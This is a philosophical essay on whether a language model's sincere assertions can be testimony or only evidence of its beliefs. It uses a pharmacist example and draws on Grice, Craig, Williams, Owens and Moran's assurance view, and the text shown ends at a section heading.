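# Whether an AI system's sincere assertions count as testimony or only as evidence about its beliefs

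## Taking a speaker's word and inferring from what a speaker says

In philosophy, a nurse who tells a patient her blood type gives testimony, just as a witness in court does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts every case in which one person tells another something. People base many of their beliefs on testimony, and they now also form beliefs from the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Philosophers disagree about whether these answers can be testimony or are only evidence from which readers must draw their own conclusions.

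Part of the disagreement predates AI, because philosophers have never settled what happens when one person takes another's word. Some hold that a sincere speaker directly expresses a belief and is answerable for it, so others may ask for her reasons and expect her to defend or withdraw what she said. Others hold that asserting is a deliberate act of giving one's word. Still others hold that whatever anyone says is only evidence. Each view sets a different standard for whether an AI's assertions count as testimony.

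### Three uses of one answer

Take a user who asks a language model whether she can take two medicines together. The model answers, "No, I believe that is dangerous."

She can believe the combination is dangerous because the model told her so, as she would if a pharmacist had told her. Or she can treat the answer as evidence of what the model believes, then infer that the belief is probably true because the model was trained on so much medical text. Or she can ignore the model's beliefs and treat the output like a thermometer reading, relying on it because such outputs have matched the facts in the past.

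She leaves the second packet in the drawer whether she reads the model as an instrument, reasons from its belief, or takes its word. The routes differ in what would make her change her mind. Suppose she learns that the company running the model has instructed it to answer "dangerous" to every question about combining medicines. If she was reading an instrument, she now knows that it gives the same reading for every combination. If she was reasoning from the model's belief, she can no longer infer that belief from its answer, since it would have answered the same way whatever it believed. If she took its word, she also loses her reason for believing, but she has a complaint as well, because somebody has let her down, though it is hard to say who.

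Graham, in *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, sets out a common reconstruction of how a hearer gets from words to fact by way of the speaker's mind. Put in terms of a pharmacist, it runs roughly like this:

1. The pharmacist has said these words to me.
2. Someone who says these words here wants me to believe that the combination is dangerous.
3. She is honest and helpful, so she would not want me to believe it unless she believed it herself.
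4. She is competent, so she would not believe it without a reason.
5. So there is a reason to believe it, and I do.

Graham does not suppose that anyone at the counter recites this reasoning. The steps can be quick and unconscious, and a hearer may simply take honesty and competence for granted. Graham also describes a hearer who reasons this way as *believing the speaker*, which makes it harder to keep the first two uses apart. On that account, taking someone's word involves nothing beyond this reasoning. Theories of testimony divide mainly over whether it involves something more.

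A shorter inference leaves out the speaker's belief. In the form the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the hearer reasons that this speaker, or similar speakers, have generally been right about such things, so this one is probably right now. The same argument works for a thermometer, so a user who reasons this way about a model does not need the model to believe anything.

She does need to interpret it, however. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that someone who sees a clock showing six seconds past 1:55 normally concludes that it is about 1:55, or even about two. People can interpret a chatbot's output in the same way. Our user might conclude only that warnings about this pair of medicines are common in print. Iizuka therefore sorts beliefs by how the hearer regards the source, not by what the source is. The hearer can regard it as a testifier and take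 its output at face value, or as an instrument and interpret its output. People also regard each other as instruments, for instance when a relative calls every cold pneumonia.

### Assertion, telling and sincerity

To assert is to claim that something is the case, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, or more fully, to say that something is so in a way that presents it as true. A speaker can utter declarative words without asserting them. Someone who says "If these medicines interact, the leaflet will mention it" utters the words "these medicines interact" but does not assert that they do. The phrase "presents it as true" only roughly defines assertion, since a person who guesses also presents something as true in a weaker sense.

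Telling is narrower than asserting. A speaker who tells someone something addresses that person and intends them to believe it on the speaker's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill, who says that the station is closed without noticing that Lisa has left the room. Bill has arguably asserted this, but he has not told Lisa.

An assertion is sincere when the speaker asserts what she takes herself to believe. A sincere assertion can be false, as when a pharmacist misremembers a table, and a liar can say something true by accident. The definition includes "takes herself to" because people are sometimes mistaken about their own minds, and a language model might be mistaken about whatever it has in place of a mind. Philosophers use the word "express" in two ways. In much of the literature on speech acts, as Graham notes, a speaker can express a belief she does not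 have, and she only has to offer her words openly as a reason to think she has it. Other philosophers reserve "express" for cases where the speaker has the belief.

The word "testimony" also has several senses, according to Graham, and the broadest covers any speech act that presents something as true. In that sense, the question about AI systems would nearly reduce to whether they can assert. The dispute is about a more demanding sense, in which testimony is an assertion that a hearer can believe on the speaker's word, and not only by inference from the fact that the speaker said it.

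### Grice's photograph and drawing

The philosopher Paul Grice made the classic attempt to say what telling adds to showing. *Meaning* (Grice 1957) begins with a murderer who leaves B's handkerchief at the scene so that the detective will believe B did it. The murderer intends to produce a belief but has told the detective nothing, and the trick works only if the detective doesn't recognize the intention. Making the intention open is not enough to make an act telling. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but he is still not telling her so.

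Grice then compares two ways of informing Mr X that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. One is to show him a photograph of the pair. The other is to draw him a picture of it. The photograph would do its work if Mr X came across it by accident, so his recognising that somebody wants him to believe something is more or less beside the point. The drawing is different. Unless Mr X takes it that the person drawing means to inform him, and isn't just doodling, he has no reason to conclude anything about his wife. (A course text from the Open University remarks that Grice was writing before people commonly manipulated photographs. Mr X might now want to know who was showing him the picture, and why.)

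From this Grice gets a rough definition. A speaker means something by an utterance when

- she intends it to produce a belief in an audience,
- she intends the audience to recognise that intention, and
- she intends the recognition to be part of what brings the belief about.

He adds that the recognition must give the audience a reason to respond, and not merely cause the response. If someone were built so that he blushed whenever he recognised that a certain grunt was meant to make him blush, the grunt would still mean nothing.

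A pharmacist can use both methods. She can point to the right line in a printed table of interactions, or she can say "don't take those together". A language model's answer resembles the drawing, because words on a screen are not a trace of what two drugs do in a body. But the definition requires a speaker with intentions about her audience, and it isn't obvious that the model has any. Grice faced a smaller version of this difficulty with traffic lights. He was inclined to say that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the town corporation, meant it by that change. He still thought that some reference to somebody's intentions remained. One could similarly look to the intentions of a chatbot's developers, but they never considered this user's two medicines.

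The contrast also does not settle what the hearer does with the speaker's intention once she recognises it. In Graham's reconstruction, she reasons from it as she would from any other fact about the speaker. Richard Moran, the chief defender of the assurance view, starts from the same pair of cases and reaches the opposite conclusion.

### Craig's informant and source of information

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig draws a related distinction by asking what people need a concept of knowledge for. He starts from people who depend on one another for information and have to pick out whom to ask. On his account, the concept of knowledge marks those worth asking, whom he calls informants, as opposed to mere sources of information. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella 2026), following the philosopher Miranda Fricker, describes an informant as an agent who conveys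 information and a source as a state of affairs from which an inquirer may be able to learn it.

One person can be both a source of information and an informant. A pharmacist who turns pale on hearing the names of the two medicines is a source of information, and when she says "don't" she is an informant. According to a teaching handout by Andow, the difference matters to Craig because an informant is more convenient to use than a mere source, and because working together in a community has its own psychology. Craig also holds that someone who doesn't believe a claim doesn't know it, and is at best a potential source of information about it, not an informant. On this view, whether a language model can be an informant depends on whether it has beliefs, which is itself disputed.

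Petruzella tries to avoid that dispute by looking at how people behave. People check a thermometer's calibration, but they don't argue with it or ask whether it is honest. With chatbots, they push back, accept "you're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, and get annoyed at evasion, as they would with an informant. This description seems accurate, although Petruzella bases it on introspection and on how companies design their products, and does not offer it as social science. But it describes users, who might be wrong to treat chatbots as informants. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers a way to accept that users behave this way without accepting that chatbots are informants. On this view, users engage in make-believe with the chatbot and learn about the world through it by "quasi-testimony", which Mallory connects with learning from scientific instruments.

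### "It is dangerous" and "I believe it is dangerous"

The model's answer to our user combines a plain statement about medicines ("No") with a sentence that is grammatically a statement about the model itself ("I believe that is dangerous").

The difference seldom matters between people. Somebody who says "There are black swans" has made a claim about swans, not about herself. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if she gives the same reply when asked what she believes, she has in effect said that she believes it. That second assertion is false if she lacks the belief, whatever the truth about swans. In practice, a speaker who is ready to make one of these assertions is ready to make the other. This is why "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" sounds absurd even though it could be true, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. People also often say "I believe"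 just to soften a claim, so a pharmacist who says it about some pills is still making a claim about the pills.

We cannot assume that a language model that is reliable about a subject is also reliable about its own beliefs, or the reverse. A model trained on a great deal of accurate pharmacology may be reliable about which drugs clash, while its use of "I believe" comes from the habits of the people who wrote its training text. It would then be worth consulting about medicines but not about what it believes. A model could also accurately report an internal state that is wrong about the drugs. The two kinds of reliability need different checks, because a reference book can settle whether a drug combination is dangerous but not what the model believes.

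### How a language model comes to give an answer

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In pretraining, developers give a neural network an enormous body of text and adjust its internal weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The network computes the probability of each possible next token given those before it. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" a high probability. The resulting model continues text plausibly but is poor at conversation. Given a question about two medicines, it might continue with another patient's question, as in a web forum. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples of prompts and responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Post-training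 also does much to determine the persona, which is the character in whose voice the model answers, usually a helpful assistant. The "I" in "I believe that is dangerous" appears to refer to this character.

When the user types her question, the company has often put its own instructions in front of it, which she does not see and which might call for caution on medical topics. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, usually with some element of chance (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the network again. So the same question may get "No, I believe that is dangerous" on one occasion and "Usually fine, but ask your pharmacist" on another. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from this process that the system only predicts words and that talk of belief is out of place. The inference overlooks post-training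 and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system now does. Researchers have to study the trained network to find out what it does.

### The patient and the researcher

For someone relying on advice, a natural hope is that she can sort good answers from bad. Iizuka gives a simple model of this. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true, and *b* the probability that the user sorts it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an output she believes is true is

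*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.9, this comes to about 0.93, so a sharp user can get good beliefs out of a mediocre source. These numbers are illustrative, and *b* may be much lower in practice. If the user is only guessing, *b* is 0.5 and the formula gives back *a*, so her sorting has added nothing. A patient who asks about two medicines because she knows nothing about either may not do much better than that. She could still judge by the manner of the answer, as people do with each other, but Iizuka notes that nobody knew whether an AI's false outputs can be detected in the way human falsehoods can. Treating the program as a person may even lead her to apply the wrong tests. She must then rely on the model's track record on drug interactions, if she can find it, or simply trust the answer. She can ask a pharmacist for reasons and hold the pharmacist to what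 was said, but it is much less clear whether anyone is answerable in this way for what a model says.

A researcher who asks a model about itself faces an added problem, because the training that taught the model to talk also shaped what it says about itself. Petruzella, who acknowledges using the model Claude Opus 4.5 in writing the paper, calls this the "credibility trap". If developers train a model to say that it is conscious, that it isn't, or that it is uncertain, that answer is suspect. The trap does not show that any particular report is false, and it affects some kinds of self-report more than others. Petruzella separates reports of uncertainty or of limits, reports of preference, talk of finding something interesting, and outright claims to have experiences. A researcher can test the first kind by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, for example over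 a few thousand questions about medicines. A good match would show that the stated confidence is a useful guide to facts about the medicines, but not that the model had examined a belief of its own and reported it.

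## The view that sincere assertion directly expresses belief

If you ask someone at a window whether it is raining, she looks out and tells you. She doesn't normally check what she believes first and then decide whether to report it accurately. Philosophers who hold the direct-expression view treat this as the basic case of telling. They think her answer puts her belief into words, and that the belief is what she is accountable for.

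Bernard Williams (2002) developed such an account of assertion in *Truth and Truthfulness*, while asking why people value truth at all. He imagines a simple society whose members have to pool what they know. To do this, they need Accuracy, which is taking trouble to get things right, and Sincerity, which at its simplest is saying what one believes. Miranda Fricker, in her foreword to the 2025 edition, describes these as dispositions without which a society could not share information. People with these dispositions use assertions to inform each other, but Williams denies that informing anyone is part of what an assertion is.

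### How Williams defines assertion

Williams reaches his definition by discarding simpler ones. He starts with one close to Grice's, that to assert something is to utter words in order to make a hearer believe it. John Searle's example shows that this is too loose. An American prisoner in the Second World War wants his Italian guards to think he is German, so he recites the only German sentence he knows, a line of verse about lemon trees, but he hasn't asserted that he is German. Williams therefore adds that the sentence must mean what the speaker wants the hearer to believe.

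He thinks the repaired definition still fails, because people constantly assert what their hearers already know. A parent says "The cat just jumped off the wall" to a child who has just watched it jump. The parent is giving the child words for a belief it already has, not informing it of anything. Adults at exhibitions and landmarks similarly tell each other what they can both see, and so find out where they agree.

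Suppose we leave the hearer out, then, and say that to assert something is to express a belief by uttering a sentence with the right meaning. Now liars never assert anything, since Williams holds that a speaker can only express a belief she has. One could say that a liar *pretends* to express a belief. But so does someone who says "That was very amusing" after an embarrassing joke, and she has asserted neither that it was amusing nor that it wasn't. Unlike the liar, she isn't trying to mislead anyone. Williams ends up with a definition that has an "or" in it. A speaker asserts that P when she utters a sentence that means that P, and in doing so

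- she expresses her belief that P, or
- she intends the person she is addressing to think that she believes that P.

He offers this as an account of what assertion centrally is. He doesn't claim to give strict necessary and sufficient conditions for assertion, which he thinks nobody can do without circularity.

Williams explains honest assertion first and treats the liar as someone who imitates it. He objects that a simpler account, on which every speaker, honest or not, intends her hearer to think that she believes what she says, models honest talk on lying. An honest speaker may not care whether anyone thinks her sincere. Another account says that every speaker intends her words to pass for the expression of a belief, but nobody can understand this without already understanding what it is to express a belief. When the speaker is sincere, Williams calls her statement a "direct expression"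 of her belief. Her belief that it is raining might also show when she reaches for an umbrella, but he thinks no expression of it could be better than the sentence "It is raining".

### Why a lie needs a motive

Williams holds that expressions of belief, in their most primitive form, are spontaneous. The woman at the window can choose not to answer, but if she simply answers, her belief determines what she says, and she has to adjust the content to say anything else. Her answer is therefore involuntary "as to what" but not "as to whether". Sincerity at this level is only openness, a lack of inhibition.

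Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, spells out the asymmetry, although he rejects much of what Williams builds on it. A speaker's choice to say what she thinks, rather than something she doesn't, normally needs no explanation, but if she says something else, we can ask what she wanted to achieve. A patient might ask a pharmacist why she thinks two medicines are dangerous together, but it would be odd for him to ask why she decided to give him her real opinion, unless he knew, say, that her employer wanted her to sell both.

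It follows that sincere speakers usually don't have to find out what they believe. Williams says that, in the simplest case, speakers encounter their own belief as what they would spontaneously say. The pharmacist can say "It's dangerous" without first inspecting her mind.

Williams also concludes that a speaker needs no special standing to assert something. Other philosophers think that she at least claims such standing. Goldberg, for example, has characterised testimony as the speaker's representing herself as in an authoritative position on the truth of what she says. Williams tests this idea by comparing assertions with commands. If a man with no authority orders me to do something, his order gives me no reason to do it, though I may have other reasons. One might think that a speaker who lacks knowledge similarly gives her hearer no reason to believe her. Williams replies that a hearer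 who hesitates is doubting either that the speaker believes what she says or that her belief is true. Both doubts make sense because assertions express beliefs, so we need no further rule about who is entitled to assert.

The asymmetry concerns which statements call for a special explanation, so it is compatible with a great deal of lying and doesn't imply that people are honest by nature. Williams insists that nobody can derive a reason not to lie from what assertions are. Aquinas and Kant both thought that a lie perverts the purpose of speech, but Williams answers that once someone can ask herself "Shall I tell the truth?", she can't answer by appealing to that purpose. She needs other reasons, such as an interest in keeping the other person's trust, or a settled sense that trustworthiness is worth having for its own sake.

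### Owens on testimony and memory

In *Testimony and Assertion* (2006), David Owens argues that an assertion transmits knowledge from one person to another by expressing belief. He rejects the rival assurance model, which treats asserting as something like promising.

Suppose our pharmacist has studied the trials and so knows that the two medicines are dangerous together. She tells the patient this, and her statement expresses her belief. He understands her, trusts her, and comes to believe the same thing. If all goes well, he now knows it too, although he has never seen a trial and couldn't follow one.

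On a transmission account of this kind, the patient acquires the pharmacist's own knowledge or justification, so his belief is as well grounded as hers. In Graham's reconstruction, the hearer builds his own justification. The difference matters if the trials were badly run. A patient who reasons from the pharmacist's excellent record may then have a good argument for a belief that rests on bad science, while one who takes over her belief inherits its faults, however sensible he was to trust her.

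The pharmacist is responsible for her belief. If the patient asks "Why?", she has to defend the claim that the combination is dangerous or give it up. He could have asked her the same question if he had learned her opinion from a note on her desk. By speaking, she gives him an occasion to ask, but she takes on no responsibility beyond the one she already had for believing it.

Williams has a similar picture of chains of speakers, in which A tells B something and B tells C. He thinks that if A knows it and the chain is reliable, C can come to know it too, even without knowing that the chain is reliable. But he also points out that a message can pass through people who repeat a sentence without understanding it. Such a messenger has no belief about the matter, so he can't be transmitting his own knowledge of it. A defender of the direct-expression view can reply that the messenger is carrying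 someone else's testimony, not testifying himself, and that any question about reasons should go to its author.

Owens compares the epistemology of testimony with that of memory, and the pharmacist's own case shows why. Suppose she studied the trials ten years ago and has since forgotten every detail. She still knows that the combination is dangerous. She has kept the belief, along with whatever justification it had. She isn't inferring it from her strong feeling about the combination and her tendency to be right when she feels strongly about medicines. Remembering adds no justification, so if she had formed the belief from a careless reading, it would be no better justified ten years later.

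The patient relies on the pharmacist roughly as the pharmacist relies on her younger self. Both depend on evidence they can't now produce, yet both can have knowledge. The comparison also suggests that knowledge can be passed on without an assurance, since remembering a fact doesn't involve accepting a promise from oneself.

The analogy between testimony and memory is imperfect. A speaker can adjust what she says in order to deceive, and memory has nothing quite like this, though wishful thinking may come close. The patient also has to understand a sentence, whereas the pharmacist can go on believing what she believed yesterday without one. On the other hand, the patient can ask the pharmacist for her reasons, which she can't do with her younger self.

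### Answering for a belief one did not choose

Holding the pharmacist responsible for her belief may seem wrong, because people usually hold each other responsible for what they do on purpose, and she did not adopt this belief on purpose. Williams himself insists that nobody can change a belief at will. If someone offered her a thousand pounds to believe that the combination was safe, she could say she believed it, but she couldn't make herself believe it.

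Owens has argued more generally that belief, intention and action each involve a different kind of control and carry a different kind of responsibility. On Pamela Hieronymi's account of responsibility for belief, in *Responsibility for Believing* (2008), someone who believes that the medicines are dangerous together has settled the question of whether they are. This makes her answerable for her answer, because other people can ask which considerations she took to bear on the question. She is answerable even if she did not choose her belief, in the way that someone who adds up a bill correctly does not choose the total.

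The same account explains why the thousand pounds would not work. The money is a reason to *want* to believe that the combination is safe, but it has no bearing on whether the combination is safe, so taking it would not help answer that question. People do have what Hieronymi calls "evaluative control" over their beliefs, which they exercise when they change their answer because they see the considerations differently. She contrasts this with managing one's own mind from outside, for instance by paying a hypnotist. Williams discusses a famous example of such management, Pascal's advice to the unbeliever to condition himself into faith because he has so much to lose if God exists. Williams thinks this can succeed only if the convert later forgets how he came by the belief, or has some story that connects the method with the truth, such as that God in his wisdom set him on this path.

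*Learning Belief from Assertion* offers a related characterisation of belief as a state to which the believer is "deliberatively related". To ascribe a belief to someone is to take him to be related to it in this way. If I ask a man why he thinks the bank is closed, I am asking for his reasons, and "No idea, I just do" would be a disappointing reply. If I ask why he has a headache, however, I am asking about causes, and his doctor may know more about them than he does.

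Someone can be open to the question without having a good answer to it. The pharmacist who has forgotten the trials can only say that she learned this in her training and has never come across anything to the contrary. That is a weak defence, though many people have nothing better for most of what they know. She can still take a new study into account and withdraw what she said. If she couldn't, it would be hard to call her answerable for the belief at all.

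### The liar and the exam candidate

Williams defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive the hearer about its content. A pharmacist who wants to sell both packets might say "They're perfectly safe together" while believing the opposite. By Williams's definition she has made an assertion, because she intends the patient to think that she believes what she says. But she has no such belief for him to take over. She also hasn't settled the question in favour of safety, so on Hieronymi's account she has no such belief to answer for. The patient will still hold her responsible, and he will be angrier than if she had made a mistake.

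The natural reply is that a lie is an action with a purpose, and she is responsible for it just as she is for anything else she does to a customer. By pretending to have the belief, she also invites the questions an honest speaker would face, and she has to make up answers. The view even handles lucky lies sensibly. If the medicines turn out to be safe, the patient has a true belief, but he hasn't learned anything from her, because she had no such knowledge to pass on.

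I think the reply succeeds, but it has a drawback. The honest and the dishonest pharmacist can say the same sentence in the same tone, yet on this view they owe the patient different things for saying it. Philosophers who think a speaker's responsibility comes from the act of asserting can explain both pharmacists' responsibility in the same way.

Moran raises a different problem, using the example of a student taking an exam. The teacher asks what caused the American Civil War, and the student gives the account from the lectures, which played down the role of slavery. He reproduces it well but doesn't believe it. He also isn't trying to mislead the teacher about the war or about his own opinions, since neither of them is concerned with what he thinks. Moran sees no reason to deny that the student is making assertions, yet neither half of Williams's definition fits him.

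Williams can point out that he never claimed to give strict conditions. A defender could also say that the student is only displaying what was in the lectures, as if every sentence began "According to the course". This is a bit strained, since a classmate who believed the lectures might give the same answer, and she would seem to be asserting every line of it. But the example counts more against the definition of assertion than against the account of testimony, because the teacher isn't learning about the Civil War from the student. Someone who overheard the student and took his word for it would have misunderstood what he was doing.

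### The speaker who is wrong about his own belief

Moran also describes a man who has a repressed belief that he is a coward but thinks he doesn't believe it. If he says "I'm no coward", he is sincere, because he is saying what he thinks he believes. If for some private purpose he says "I'm a coward", he is insincere, even though his words match his actual belief. So matching the speaker's actual belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for a statement to be sincere. Moran takes this to show that sincerity can't matter to hearers simply as a guarantee of access to what the speaker believes.

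Williams's account suggests a reply. He warns against picturing beliefs as separate items already stored in the mind, ready to be voiced. Many passing thoughts are closer to guesses or wishes. Often such a thought becomes a belief only when someone asks about it, and the person has to decide what he is prepared to say under oath, or to a friend who needs to know. He decides by considering the reasons to think it is true, not by examining his existing dispositions. If the man in Moran's example thinks honestly about how he has behaved and concludes that he is no coward, then he believes it, whatever he also believes at some other level, and his statement directly expresses that conclusion.

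This works less well if he never weighed anything and just likes to think of himself as brave. Williams remarks that it is a short way from finding a thought pleasant to believing it. If the man has come to believe he is brave, his statement expresses a belief, though a badly grounded one, and his hearer inherits the bad grounds. If he merely has a fluent habit of describing himself as brave, without believing it, a defender of the view should probably admit that his sincere statement is not testimony, even though he and his hearer both think it is.

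Self-deception is mostly confined to certain topics, such as people's courage, their motives and whom they love. It is much harder to see how the pharmacist could be wrong about whether she believes that two medicines interact, because when someone asks her what she believes, she thinks about the medicines. So self-deception is a serious difficulty for taking people's word about themselves, but a much smaller one for taking their word about pharmacology.

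### The speaker who chooses to speak

Suppose the pharmacist is off duty, standing in a queue, and hears a stranger mention the two medicines. She wonders whether it is any of her business, decides that it is, and tells him. She has spoken deliberately and for a reason, so one might conclude that telling is a deliberate act after all.

On Williams's distinction, the pharmacist decided whether to speak, but her belief determined what she said. Williams supports this by comparing assertions with promises. A promise protects the other person because people can change their intentions on a whim, but they can't change their beliefs that way. The pharmacist may learn something new and may then have reason to run after the stranger and warn him, but she can't wake up tomorrow and simply prefer to think that the medicines are safe. The stranger therefore doesn't need her to bind herself to her belief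 as she would if she promised to meet him on Thursday.

But people also choose which of their beliefs to voice, and they can use that choice to mislead. In one of Williams's examples, a woman tells you, "Someone has been opening your mail." You assume she means someone else, then find out that she did it. She said something true and believed it, so by Williams's definition she did not lie, but you would be unwise to trust her again. She exploited what Grice called a conversational implicature, something a speaker conveys by choosing to say one thing and not another. Williams rejects the tradition that treats lies as uniquely wicked and excuses misleading truths. Some people who wanted to avoid lying went further and silently added words that made their statements true. In 1606, a Father Ward swore that he was no priest and later explained that he had meant a priest of Apollo at Delphi.

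Williams concludes that anyone who relies on what a person said inevitably relies on more than what she said. This limits the direct-expression view. It explains how you can learn from the woman that someone has been opening your mail, since she knew it and said it, but not your complaint against her, which concerns what she chose to leave out. A defender can grant that speakers are responsible for such choices, as they are for other actions, and still hold that the knowledge passes by way of the belief. But much ordinary advice consists of choosing what to mention. A pharmacist who describes the mild side effects and omits the serious one can mislead a patient while expressing only true beliefs.

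### What a speaker needs in order to testify

On the direct-expression view, a speaker must have the belief that her sentence states. She must hold it for reasons, which means she has settled a question and would answer it differently if the considerations looked different to her. And the belief must lead her to speak without a further decision to present it as true.

A thermometer has no beliefs, so it can't express one. The exam candidate has beliefs about the Civil War, but they don't produce his answers. Likewise, if the chatbot were instructed to call every combination of medicines dangerous, its answer wouldn't come from a belief about these two, even if it had a correct one.

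On Williams's definition, a speaker needs a particular intention towards her hearer only if she is insincere. This makes testifying much easier than it is on theories that follow Grice, where the speaker has to intend her audience to recognise what she intends. Hinchman, in *Assertion and Testimony*, points out that small children apparently can't attribute such complicated intentions about intentions to other people, but they do tell people things, and so do adults who are tired or not paying attention. Hinchman defends a theory of this sort and thinks the problem is soluble. He compares a parent who makes promises to a child too young to understand them fully, and who teaches the child how promising works by doing so. The direct-expression view doesn't need a solution, because a three-year-old who has seen the cat on the roof can testify to it just by saying so.

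Hinchman also disputes the order in which Williams explains things. He treats telling somebody something as basic, and a bare assertion as what is left when there is no actual addressee. He argues too that a speaker can sincerely assert something without judging it true. If he is right, sincerity doesn't require the belief that Williams includes in it. The self-deceived man already shows that a speaker can be sincere without that belief, but Williams can treat him as a departure from the simple case, whereas Hinchman's claim is about sincere assertion in general.

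If the direct-expression view is correct, a system that had beliefs but no communicative intentions could still testify. Suppose a machine had concluded that two medicines interact, would revise that conclusion in the light of new evidence, and produced the sentence "They interact" because that was its conclusion. It would not have to want anyone to believe it, or even be aware of an audience. A user who believed it could acquire its knowledge as the patient acquires the pharmacist's, and she could sensibly ask for its reasons. The machine could be wrong, but by Williams's definition it could not lie to her, because a lie requires an intention to deceive.

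Williams doesn't draw this conclusion and might not have welcomed it. When he discusses trust, he stresses that the people in his imagined society are human beings who have desires and temptations and know this about each other, not devices with predictable behaviour. Moran would object more directly that the machine has only revealed its belief, and that the user still has no one whose word they can take.

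## The view that asserting is a deliberate act of giving one's word

Angus Ross argued in 1986 that a speaker cannot treat her own words as evidence of what they state. When the pharmacist says "They're dangerous together", the patient can treat her sentence as evidence, but she can't, because she chooses what to say. She is free to say "They're perfectly safe", so she can't learn about the medicines from her own choice to say "dangerous". Ross concluded that she can't honestly offer her words to the patient as evidence either. Instead, she offers a guarantee by taking responsibility for the truth of what she says, and he believes her by accepting that guarantee.

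Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, describes a similar asymmetry with intentions. A man decides not to drink tonight and says so to the friend he is meeting at a bar. Perhaps he always says this and then gives in. Even so, his own belief that he won't drink follows from his decision, not from his record. The friend can go by the record or accept the statement as the expression of an intention, which Faulkner calls taking the "participant stance".

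But Ross's argument concerns the speaker's position. The patient doesn't choose the pharmacist's words, so for him they may be excellent evidence, and she may know that they are. The argument therefore needs a further step about what the hearer gets. Ross held that he gets something like a moral entitlement to believe what he is told, which, in a phrase quoted in *Retraction and Testimonial Justification*, "stems directly from the speaker's responsibility for its truth". If the belief turns out to be false, nobody can accuse him of carelessness in forming it.

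Philosophers call this the assurance view. Richard Moran took it up from Ross and gave the best-known defence of it in two 2005 papers. *Getting Told and Being Believed* is about believing a speaker, as distinct from believing her statement. *Problems of Sincerity* is about why a hearer should care whether the speaker is sincere.

### Souls that need no speech

Moran begins the second paper with the third-century philosopher Plotinus, who imagined souls that have left their bodies and reached heaven. They never speak, because every being there is, "as it were, an eye", and they know one another's thoughts directly. Moran thinks this ideal lies behind a familiar view of sincerity. On that view, we value sincere words because they are the closest we can get to seeing what someone believes, and we value that person's beliefs as a guide to the facts. Speech is then a poor substitute for seeing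 beliefs directly, which would also spare us the risk of lies.

His case against this view goes roughly as follows:

1. If a speaker's words mattered to a hearer only as a sign of her belief, he would lose nothing by seeing the belief directly.
2. A person's attitude can be plain to see although she has not expressed it to anyone.
3. When she does express it to someone, she takes responsibility for it, which she doesn't do by letting it show.
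4. Telling someone something is expressing a belief to that person.
5. So a hearer who only saw the belief would lose something, because nobody would have taken responsibility for what he came to believe.

One could object to the first step because people have no better way than speech to find out what others believe. Nobody could work out the pharmacist's opinion of an obscure drug by watching her. Moran can agree, because his example of the souls is meant to show what would be missing even if we did have a better way. Most critics instead attack the conclusion. They grant that the hearer would lose something, but deny that the loss has anything to do with whether his belief is true.

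### An apology when the remorse is plain

Moran supports the second and third steps with the example of apologies. If a man carelessly misses a close friend's wedding and later stands at her door, close to tears, she can see that he is sorry. His face is a better guide to his feelings than any sentence, since sentences are easier to fake. She still wants him to say it. When he does, he owns up to his remorse and addresses it to her, and until then she doesn't know whether he is willing to do that.

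Moran distinguishes an impersonal sense of "express", in which remorse expresses itself in a man's face, from a personal sense, in which a man expresses his remorse. He also borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the expression someone gives and the expression he gives off. To tell the two senses apart, suppose we say that a woman's walk expressed confidence and then learn that she had none. We would take back what we said about her walk. But if she had announced that she was confident, she would still have expressed confidence.

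Words can express a state of mind in either sense, so the distinction isn't between words and other behaviour. A liar expresses, in the personal sense, a belief she doesn't have. Her elaborate story may also express, in the impersonal sense, her real contempt for her audience.

A hearer can learn from both kinds of expression. When the pharmacist turns pale at the names of the two medicines, the patient has to work out why. The combination may be dangerous, or she may have just recognised his surname. She may not know that she turned pale. When she says "Those are dangerous together", she vouches for that statement, but not for everything he might gather from her manner. He can also ask what she means by "dangerous" and how she knows.

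Moran adds that if telling only made a belief available, a liar would have a good excuse. She could say that she had merely supplied evidence about her beliefs and left her hearer to draw his own conclusions. We don't accept this excuse from liars, because they direct their hearers to a conclusion and vouch for it.

The excuse is harder to dismiss when someone misleads by telling the truth. If a woman has been opening your mail and tells you "Someone has been opening your mail", the statement she vouched for is true. Moran says that a speaker also answers for the contextual significance of what she says, which might cover this case. But the more she answers for beyond her statement, the less we can explain by saying that she vouched for that specific statement.

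### Moran against "direct expression"

Moran doubts Williams's claim that sincere assertion is a direct expression of belief. Reaching for an umbrella reveals a person's belief about the weather whether or not she wants to communicate anything, but saying "It's raining" reveals it only if she means the words as an assertion and not, say, as a line from a song. Her words are also only as accurate as her knowledge of her own mind. So the assertion expresses her belief less directly than the action does. A sentence isn't always the best expression of a belief, either. In one of Moran's examples, a good mimic might better convey a belief about the quality of irritation in somebody's voice.

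Williams could accept this, since by "direct" he mostly meant that the woman at the window doesn't have to decide what to say. Moran's other, more serious criticism is that Williams ties assertion in general to the speaker's belief, when only some assertions depend on it. A teacher who leads a student through a proof makes a series of assertions, which should convince the student by their logic, whatever the teacher believes. A reader who opens a book at the sentence "The world is everything that is the case" can consider it without wondering whether the author believed it. The speaker's belief matters when she wants the hearer to believe *her*, that is, when she is telling him something. Moran's account is therefore an account of telling. The exam candidate who recites a view of the Civil War he doesn't hold is not a counterexample to it, because he makes assertions but gives the examiner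 no assurance about the war.

### From Grice's drawing to an assurance

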